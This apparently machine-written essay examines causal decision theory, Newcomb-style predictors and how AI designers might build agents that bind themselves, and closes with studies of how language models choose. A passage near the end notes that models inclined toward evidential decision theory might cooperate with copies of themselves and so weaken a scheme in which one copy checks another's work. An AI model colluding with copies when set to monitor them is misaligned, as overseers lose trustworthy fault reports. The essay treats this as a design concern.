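With the usual prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff under both methods, by $249,250 for a halfer and by about $332,667 for a thirder. The methods can disagree if the prizes are closer in size. If the opaque box can hold at most $2,500, one-boxing is still the better policy in advance, with an expected payoff of $1,875 compared with $1,625 for two-boxing. A thirder follows that policy because she calculates that one-boxing is worth about $167 more. A halfer gives too little weight to the possibility that she is in the simulation, so she takes both boxes, expecting to gain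 $125.

Thirding matches the advance plan because a thirder's credences weight each position's causal effects by how often that position occurs. A small change in policy therefore looks good to her exactly when it would have looked good in advance. With the usual prizes, one-boxing is better in advance by $499,000. The expected number of choices is 1.5, one by the real agent and 0.5 by a simulation, and dividing $499,000 by 1.5 gives $332,667, the advantage the thirder calculates for one-boxing.

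### When CDT can endorse the best plan

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this agreement extends. They use a function F to describe anything that depends on the agent, such as a predictor or a twin. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the box with probability F(p). For the coin-tossing predictor, F(p) is 0.25 + 0.5p.

They count CDT as endorsing a policy if an agent that expects to follow it at every other point sees nothing to gain by acting differently now. With suitable self-locating credences, CDT endorses a policy π exactly when

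∂E[u | π] / ∂π(a) ≤ 0 for every act a.

The condition is that no small shift toward any act raises the policy's expected utility as judged in advance. The best advance plan meets this condition because no change of any size would improve it. Whether such credences exist depends on F.

| How the prediction depends on the policy | Result |
|---|---|
| F is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts, with no negative coefficients | The predictor behaves as if it ran a fixed number of simulations, and thirding makes the best plan one that CDT endorses |
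| F is differentiable (it has a well-defined slope everywhere) | Suitable credences exist, even if no fixed number of simulations would reproduce F |
| F is continuous but not differentiable | Simulations can approximate F as closely as one likes, and some sequence of endorsed policies approaches the best plans |
| F has jumps | In some problems, no reasonable credences make CDT endorse the best plan |

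The poisoned wine shows what goes wrong with a jump. A predictor poisons a bottle if there is *any* chance that the agent will drink from it. Good wine is worth 1 to the agent, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poison is worth −100. The best plan is never to drink. Suppose the agent expects to follow this plan. If it is only a model in the predictor's mind, its choice makes no difference, since the real agent won't drink whatever the predictor does. If it is the real agent, the wine is safe and drinking it would gain 1. Any credence in being real therefore favors drinking. The proof covers every theory on which the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy of it that exists, its act counts as making the copy's matching act more likely, and it gives no credence to situations that have no chance of arising.

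A predictor that only ran the agent a few times would miss a one-in-a-billion chance of drinking, so this predictor has to inspect the policy itself. A causal designer who acts before the inspection installs a binding program that never drinks.

The results also require that different runs of the agent can randomize independently. Cooper and colleagues describe an agent that is offered two boxes at $1 each and may buy at most one. The predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box the simulation did not buy. If the simulation buys neither, the predictor picks a box at random. If the two runs can randomize independently, the agent should buy a box at random, which gains 50 cents on average. If both runs must act alike, the best plan is to buy nothing, but CDT won't endorse it. An agent that expects both runs to buy nothing thinks each box has an even chance of holding $3, so it buys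 one. The independence requirement matters for software, because two runs of a deterministic program with the same inputs, including the same random seed, always act alike. It doesn't affect the standard Newcomb's problem, because one-boxing doesn't require randomizing.

### Several plans at once

The theorems establish only that the best plan is compatible with CDT, not that a causal agent will follow it. A predictor might run two simulations of the agent and fill the box only if both take one box. If the agent expects all its runs to one-box, CDT endorses one-boxing. But if it expects them all to two-box, CDT endorses two-boxing. In that case, if the agent is one of the simulations, taking one box won't fill the box, because the other simulation will take both. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. CDT therefore endorses both policies, although one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and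 two-boxing $1,000. It even endorses one-boxing with probability 1/2,000, which is the worst policy of all and yields slightly less on average than always two-boxing.

Cooper and colleagues find the same pattern in a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. In one version, CDT with thirding endorses three policies for Dorothea: never cooperating (worth about 2.08 to her, judged in advance), cooperating about 36% of the time (about 1.68), and cooperating about 88% of the time (about 2.19). The 88% policy is the best available to her and the 36% policy is the worst. CDT endorses the 36% policy because a small shift from it in either direction makes almost no difference.

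Games can present the same problem, with a bad equilibrium that no player can escape alone. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) treats CDT with thirding as an equilibrium concept, and as an alternative to choosing the best plan in advance. A causal designer who installs the program before the simulations run avoids the problem, because her one choice determines what every run does. An agent that believes it may be simulated can therefore still have a causal reason to bind itself.

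Spohn's model also avoids the problem if the decision comes early enough. In his model a single decision influences both the act and the prediction, a feature that Cooper and colleagues point out is shared by FDT and its relatives. In the simulation argument, the agent influences only one of them. With a perfect predictor, Spohn's agent counts the full $999,000 in favor of one-boxing, twice the $499,500 counted by an agent that thinks it equally likely to be influencing the act or the prediction. With two simulations, a single decision that governs every run would favor one-boxing outright. The simulation argument lacks that advantage, but it works for someone who has never thought about predictors before, because if she accepts the argument in front of the boxes, a faithful simulation of her will have accepted it too.

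### A designer who may be simulated

Suppose an agent will rewrite itself on Monday and expects to meet a predictor who copied its code on Sunday. Whether it should still write the exception for earlier predictions depends on what the predictor did with the copy.

If the predictor only placed the old program in front of two simulated boxes, the simulation didn't include choosing a new program. An agent that is choosing a new program can therefore tell that it isn't in the simulation, and so can the new program when it reaches the boxes. Neither can change the forecast, so the exception stays. But such a predictor would be bad at predicting an agent that rewrites itself.

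A better predictor would run the old code forward through Monday's rewriting and on to Friday's choice. The agent choosing a program on Monday may then be part of Sunday's simulation, with a simulated clock that reads Monday. If it is, the program it installs will determine the forecast. Leaving out the exception gains $1,000,000 if the agent is simulated and costs $1,000 if it is real, so the threshold for its credence in being simulated is again 1/1,001. A causal designer who thought the two equally likely would drop the exception for that predictor. The same reasoning applies to Retro Blackmail if the researcher simulates the agent's chance to rewrite itself. Making itself refuse to pay saves the agent at least $100 million if it is simulated and costs at most $50 million if it is real, so it should make itself refuse if its credence in being simulated is above one-third.

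An outside engineer has less reason for doubt, because a predictor who runs only the agent's code has not simulated her.

The exception for forecasts made before installation returns if the predictor doesn't use a simulation. If the forecast rests on childhood tests, statistics about similar agents or a proof about the old code, the designer can't be inside the predictor's simulation, because there isn't one. The cut-off therefore depends on the predictor's method as well as on dates. The designer treats a forecast made before installation like a later one if the predictor simulated the installation, and as fixed if not.

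The designer often won't know which method a predictor uses. Let x be the fraction of earlier predictors who simulate the installation. There are then, on average, x simulated designers for every real one, so a thirder's credence in being simulated is x/(1 + x), which exceeds 1/1,001 if x exceeds one in a thousand. If the agent can't tell the predictors apart and even 1% of them simulate, a plain one-boxing program is better, judged in advance, than one that keeps the exception, by $9,000 per encounter. An agent that can tell them apart should keep the exception for those known not to simulate.

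Cooper and colleagues suggest that the argument might extend to those predictors too, if an agent should identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does, including a forecast that involves no simulation. With the credences they work out for this case, the designer could drop the exception more widely. But the problem doesn't determine these credences. If we model the same predictor as running two simulations and ignoring one, rather than as running only one, the agent's credence in being simulated rises from 1/2 to 2/3. CDT endorses the same policies under both models, so the credences look more like a method of calculation than like beliefs about where the agent is. A designer who wants her credences to be true has no reason to think she might be a forecast based on statistics about people like her.

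## The view that no single program is best

Nearly every predictor discussed so far rewards one-boxing, and the two-clause program is a response to such predictors. Other predictors might reward something else. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz concludes that whether followers of FDT fare better than followers of CDT depends on the environment, on what the agents care about and on how one measures success. A causal designer can accept this, because she installs whichever program has the best expected effects, and those effects vary with the agent's surroundings and values. Which programs she can install also depends on how she makes the agent, since many AI systems acquire their behavior in training and contain no clause that an engineer wrote.

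### A demon who pays two-boxers

Newcomb's Revenge, the case Schwarz used to argue against committing in advance to take one box, shows how much the environment matters. The demon fills the opaque box only for players she expects to take both boxes in Newcomb's *original* problem, so one-boxers leave with $1,000 and two-boxers with $1,001,000.

A commenter asked whether a follower of FDT would bind herself to take one box in the original problem and both in the revenge. That wouldn't help her, because the demon looks only at what she would do in the original problem. No program can collect the million from both the demon and Newcomb's predictor.

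Suppose a designer expects her agent to meet either Newcomb's predictor or the demon, and expects whichever it meets to examine the program after installation and predict without error. Compared with two-boxing, a program that one-boxes in the original problem gains $999,000 if the agent meets Newcomb's predictor and loses $1,000,000 if it meets the demon. One-boxing is therefore better only if she thinks the probability of meeting Newcomb's predictor is above about 50.03%. At even odds, two-boxing is ahead by $500. So a designer who thinks the demon is at least as likely will have her agent take both boxes from Newcomb's predictor, even though he reads the program after installation. She still ranks policies by the effects of installing them, but that ranking no longer favors one-boxing in the original problem. Son-of-CDT, understood as whatever program a causal designer selects, therefore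 depends on what she expects her agent to meet.

### Which problems are fair

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated this kind of case. They mention a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone she expects to two-box in Newcomb's problem, and grant that in such cases "no decision theory is safe". They claim only that FDT is superior in what they call fair problems. Informally, a problem is fair if the agent has accurate beliefs and its outcome "depends only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand". They report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

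This criterion does exclude Newcomb's Revenge. Two players who face the demon can both take both boxes and still leave with sums a million dollars apart, because they would choose differently in another problem. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor responds only to what the player will do in that problem.

Schwarz sees no difference in fairness between the two. As he describes it, each demon gives a million dollars to anyone she believes to have a certain disposition, and only the disposition differs. He also argues that the criterion isn't neutral, because its results vary with the meaning of "depends", and FDT comes out ahead only on a meaning made to fit it. If "depends" means evidential dependence, followers of EDT will often outperform followers of FDT, and will say that this is the right standard. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome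 depends partly on what is already in the opaque box, which the player can't control.

That is a good objection to using fair problems to compare theories. It matters less to a designer who acts before the forecast, since what she installs does causally affect the contents of the box. But she has no reason to consider only fair problems. If her agent is going to meet the demon, the million it loses there is worth as much as the million it would gain from Newcomb's predictor.

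The criterion also requires a way of telling where one dilemma ends and another begins. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent will face Newcomb's problem or the revenge, and a single predictor prepares the boxes for both. This could be described as a single dilemma with two branches, much like counterfactual mugging, in which the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. Described that way, it may well be fair, and the best policy is to take both boxes in each branch. FDT can also recommend this policy, because the version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer chooses a whole policy at once. FDT is therefore not outperformed in the combined case, but the case shows that even FDT's advice about Newcomb's problem can change with what else the agent might have faced.

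Yudkowsky and Soares describe another difficulty in a footnote. Someone keeps a copy of an agent that follows FDT and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The original always loses this game, while followers of CDT or EDT might win. The game seems to meet the criterion as stated, since nothing outside the dilemma affects the outcome, but they find it intuitively unfair. They would rather compare the FDT agent's result with how a CDT agent does against a copy of *itself*, but they don't know how to make such translations in general.

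### Ranking theories by their results

Greene's success-first standard ranks decision theories by how well their followers do on average across a set of appropriate problems. To apply it, one describes an agent's beliefs about its situation, imagines a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, and calculates the average payoff for each theory's followers.

In an appropriate problem, the agent's beliefs must match the objective chances, the agent must have unlimited capacity to calculate, and the rewards must not essentially refer to the decision theory it uses. Greene calls the last condition "theory-extensionality". A problem in which a demon kills followers of CDT violates this condition, so the deaths are no evidence against CDT. Greene compares this case to one in which a flu treatment does worse than a placebo because someone has poisoned every patient who received it.

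Newcomb's Revenge appears to meet all three conditions. The demon rewards anyone who would two-box in the original problem, whether that person follows CDT or just likes to have two of everything. Greene's standard therefore allows a case that Yudkowsky and Soares exclude. The case also supports Greene's suspicion that no theory does best in every appropriate problem, since theories that recommend one box in Newcomb's problem do better there than theories that recommend both, but worse in the revenge.

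One can then rank theories only relative to a chosen set of problems, with some weight on each. A designer can take the weights from her credences about which problems her agent will face. Someone asking which theory describes ideal rationality has no such set of weighted problems, and Greene doesn't supply one.

Greene's standard has a cut-off too, but it falls at the point when an agent could first adopt a decision theory. If the prediction came before the agent was born, no theory the agent adopts can affect it, and Greene says a test of such a case would measure the merits of an "agent generator". Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, had already proposed *inceptive maximization*, a rule on which an agent follows the plan that would have been best at the beginning. The rule would require an agent that rewrote itself on Monday to take one box from a predictor who read its code on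 Sunday, provided the agent already existed then. A causal designer on Monday would not install the rule, for the same reason she includes the two-boxing exception.

A designer avoids a problem that Greene finds in the causal version of Meacham's cohesive theory. That theory asks what the agent would have bound itself to do given its initial credences. If the prediction takes place at noon on July 1, 2017, the agent has to judge, without any evidence, how likely it is that this time is still to come. It should bind itself to taking one box only if that probability exceeds about 0.001, and Greene doubts that anyone could specify the probability. A designer doesn't need it if she knows when she is installing the program.

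### Changing what the agent cares about

Schwarz says that to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would keep CDT and make the agent care about others. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, such an agent might value each unit of the other player's payoff at w units of its own.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 + 2w | 3w |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 + w |

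Cooperating is better by 2w − 1 in both columns, so it dominates when w exceeds 1/2. The agent doesn't need a theory about copies to cooperate, because it values the other player's gain of two units more than its own loss of one.

How much an agent must care about the other player depends on the payoffs. In Schwarz's example, two prisoners serve one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Let w be the weight each prisoner gives to the other's years in prison relative to her own. If the other stays silent, silence is better once w exceeds 1/9. If the other confesses, staying silent adds five years to one's own sentence and takes five off the other's, so it is better only if w exceeds 1. Schwarz proposes a w of exactly 1, which makes silence better if the other stays silent and no better or worse than confessing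 if the other confesses. When w is between 1/9 and 1, each prisoner should do whatever she expects the other to do, so two copies that expect each other to confess will both confess.

Concern for others lowers an agent's own payoff when nobody returns it. Suppose the designer wants only a high payoff for her own agent, and gives it a w above 1/2 in the first game. The agent gets 2 against a copy with the same values, where two selfish CDT agents would get 1 each. But it gets one unit less than a selfish agent would against an outsider whose choice doesn't depend on the agent's, whatever the outsider does. The change of values therefore raises the agent's total payoff only if more than half of its games are against copies. The two-clause program cooperates with copies made after installation and defects against outsiders, so it does at least as well as the agent with changed values in every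 game. The designer could match it by making the agent care only about such copies, but she would then have moved the cut-off from the decision rule into the values.

An altruistic agent also behaves differently outside these games. With w at 0.6, it will give up one unit whenever someone else would gain two. That suits a designer who shares its concern for others, but not one who wanted the agent to look after her own money.

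Blackmail calls for the opposite feeling, and Schwarz suggests a sense of pride or a vengeful streak strong enough that the victim would rather bring the blackmailer down than pay. In Counterfactual Blackmail, paying moves $100 million from the agent to the researcher, while refusing costs each of them $150 million. If the agent values each dollar the researcher loses at v dollars of its own, refusing is better when −150 + 150v exceeds −100 − 100v, so v must exceed 1/5. Such an agent would also spend a dollar to cost a suspected blackmailer six, and a designer might reasonably fear this more than the blackmail. New values would not help in Retro Blackmail, because the researcher's forecast is based on the original code.

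In Newcomb's problem, changing the agent's concern for others achieves nothing. Leaving the clear box benefits nobody, and an agent that wants the money for its copies or for charity has as much reason to take the extra $1,000 as a selfish one. A designer could make the agent dislike taking the clear box enough to outweigh the $1,000, but that would only restate the one-boxing rule as a preference, and the preference would need its own exception for earlier predictions.

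Schwarz accepts that his agent would take both boxes in Newcomb-like problems, because he thinks they practically never arise in worlds like ours. He also grants that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes if they followed FDT. His design suits agents that live among people, but Oesterheld (2019) points out in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* that such problems are easy to set up for agents whose source code can be copied, so the design is less clearly adequate for software.

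### Two decision theories in one agent

Oesterheld models *reinforcement learning*, the method of training a system by rewarding what it does, as an agent whose only aim is a high score from an overseer. The overseer scores each act by estimating how much of what the designer wants it achieved. The agent and the overseer each use a decision theory, the agent to choose the act that will score best and the overseer to calculate the score.

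Let U stand for what the designer wants, a for the act and o for what the overseer observes. An evidential overseer awards a score of E[U | a, o], the expected value of U given the act and the observation. A causal overseer awards E[U | do(a), o], where do(a) is Pearl's notation for setting the act from outside. Similarly, an evidential agent evaluates an act by E[R | a] and a causal agent by E[R | do(a)], where R is the score.

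Whether the agent's choice follows its own decision theory or the overseer's depends on what the overseer sees. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90% of the time. If the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent received, she scores the agent by that sum, whichever theory she holds. The agent then faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem and follows its own theory. If the money goes into an investment that the overseer never sees, she must base the score on the act alone. An evidential overseer will award 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing. Because the agent's act causes its score, even an agent that follows CDT takes one box. A causal overseer will award 1,000 more for two-boxing than for one-boxing, so even an agent that follows EDT takes both boxes.

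| Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| CDT | EDT | Both boxes | One box |
| EDT | CDT | One box | Both boxes |
| EDT | EDT | One box | One box |

This puts a causal overseer who sees only the act in what Oesterheld calls a peculiar situation. Once the agent has taken one box, she agrees that the box was probably full and that $900,000 is the best estimate of what the agent won. But if she awards that figure, the agent will one-box, which she considers a mistake. To get the behavior she favors, she has to award a score that differs from her own estimate.

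By the same reasoning, an overseer who scores only the agent's acts could teach the two-clause program. She would give one-boxing the higher score when the predictor examined the new program and two-boxing the higher score when the predictor examined an older one, and the agent would comply whether it followed CDT or EDT. She must set the score before she learns what was in the box. As Oesterheld points out, this makes the reward less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. The analysis also covers only single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, so it does not show what an agent would learn from experience.

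### What a learner discovers by trial and error

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each action and come to favor the action with the highest estimate. It places them in environments that can respond to the learner's policy as well as its actions. The paper proves that such a learner can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one that uses only actions that are best given how the environment responds to that policy. In some environments, this prevents the learner from settling on any optimal policy.

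Newcomb's problem illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the learner takes one box with probability p, and the predictor knows p but can't foresee the individual choice, so the box is full with probability p. One-boxing brings $1,000,000p on average, and two-boxing brings $1,000 more. A learner that nearly always takes one box will sometimes try taking both, usually find the million there anyway, and raise its estimate of the value of two-boxing. As it two-boxes more often, the box is full less often, but two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead. The only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, which brings $1,000 a round, although the best policy is always to take one, which brings $1,000,000. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also gives one-boxing as the optimal strategy for this form of Newcomb's problem.

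If the predictor foresaw every individual choice, including the experimental ones, the learner would find a million dollars whenever it took one box, so it would learn to take one box. It would learn the same thing from a predictor who worked from an old copy, as long as the forecasts kept matching its choices. Neither learner would acquire the cut-off, because one takes both boxes from a predictor who responds to its current policy, and the other takes one box from a predictor whom its current program can't influence.

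A different training method could produce the cut-off without anyone writing it. Suppose the trainer tries out complete programs and keeps whichever earns the most. A predictor who reads each new program will fill the box for the one-boxing programs, so those programs will earn the most. A predictor who always consults the same old copy will leave the same contents for every program, so programs that take both boxes from him will earn $1,000 more. The trainer is making the same comparison as a causal designer, but by experiment. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to build such predictors: the environment stores a copy of the agent, trains it, and checks what it would do. A copy that trains alongside the agent would serve as the later predictor, and one whose training stops early would serve as the earlier predictor. The agent would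 still need some way to tell the two predictors apart.

### How language models choose

Language models learn from text in which people argue about Newcomb's problem, as well as from rewards, so theorems about simple learners may not describe them. DTBench is the largest set of questions for measuring their views. According to Epoch AI, it has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have correct answers and test understanding, such as what a theory recommends in a particular case. Random guessing would score 40% on them. The other 130 ask for the model's own attitude, such as whether to take one box. Anthropic reports that Emery Cooper independently checked the questions on understanding.

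Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that, among several of the company's models, those that understood the theories better also agreed more with EDT. Both understanding and agreement rose with the amount of computation a model used to answer. The card also mentions an argument that reinforcement learning should push models toward CDT, because many training algorithms select actions that cause high reward. The measured trend was in the opposite direction, but that doesn't refute the argument, since reinforcement learning is only part of how these models come to have their views.

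Agreement with EDT on this test is weak evidence about which rival to CDT a model favors. Cooper sorted 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, excluding those that also measured something else. EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of them, and only 2 depended on the difference between ordinary EDT and policy-based theories. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal poll, found that the leading models all chose one box. Its author calls it simply an exploration and suggests that the models may be repeating the answer most favored in their training text.

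In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) measured models' choices instead of their opinions. They told nine models how similar the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma was, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten choices from each model at each level. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of ten choices at 80% similarity, but in none at 100%. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout.

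The models' written reasoning explains some of these differences. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it couldn't influence, as CDT recommends. Other models took the similarity score b as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and usually assumed that it would otherwise defect. With the payoffs used here, cooperating is then worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, so a model should cooperate when b exceeds 50%. A few models assumed instead that the other player would otherwise do the opposite of what they did, which raises the threshold to 75%.

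A causal designer's agent would have to determine where the similarity came from. A score of 90% might describe an imperfect copy made after installation, or an agent built by a second laboratory whose staff had read the same textbooks, and the agent should cooperate only with the copy. Kundu and colleagues found that cooperation among the models in this experiment hardly depended on which data the score came from, and that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that represented random noise. Some models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Several cooperated less when the instructions described differences between the players instead of similarities. So a designer can clearly change how these models choose, but their choices also shift with changes that should make no difference.

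A causal designer may also not want her models to cooperate with each other. Anthropic notes that models inclined toward EDT might cooperate without direct interaction, which could make it harder to use them to monitor themselves. A company that sets one copy to check another's work would prefer the checker to report faults regardless of what the other copy would do in its place. For that task, the designer would choose a program that doesn't cooperate with its copies, even if she installed it before making the copies.

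The similarity scores and the rates of agreement with EDT don't show whether a model can apply the cut-off. A direct test would keep the predictor's accuracy at 99% and vary only what the predictor had examined, such as the current model or a version from before its last round of training. A model following CDT would always take both boxes, and one following EDT or FDT would always take one. Only a model that had learned the two-clause program would take one box when the predictor had examined the current version and both when the predictor had examined the old one.
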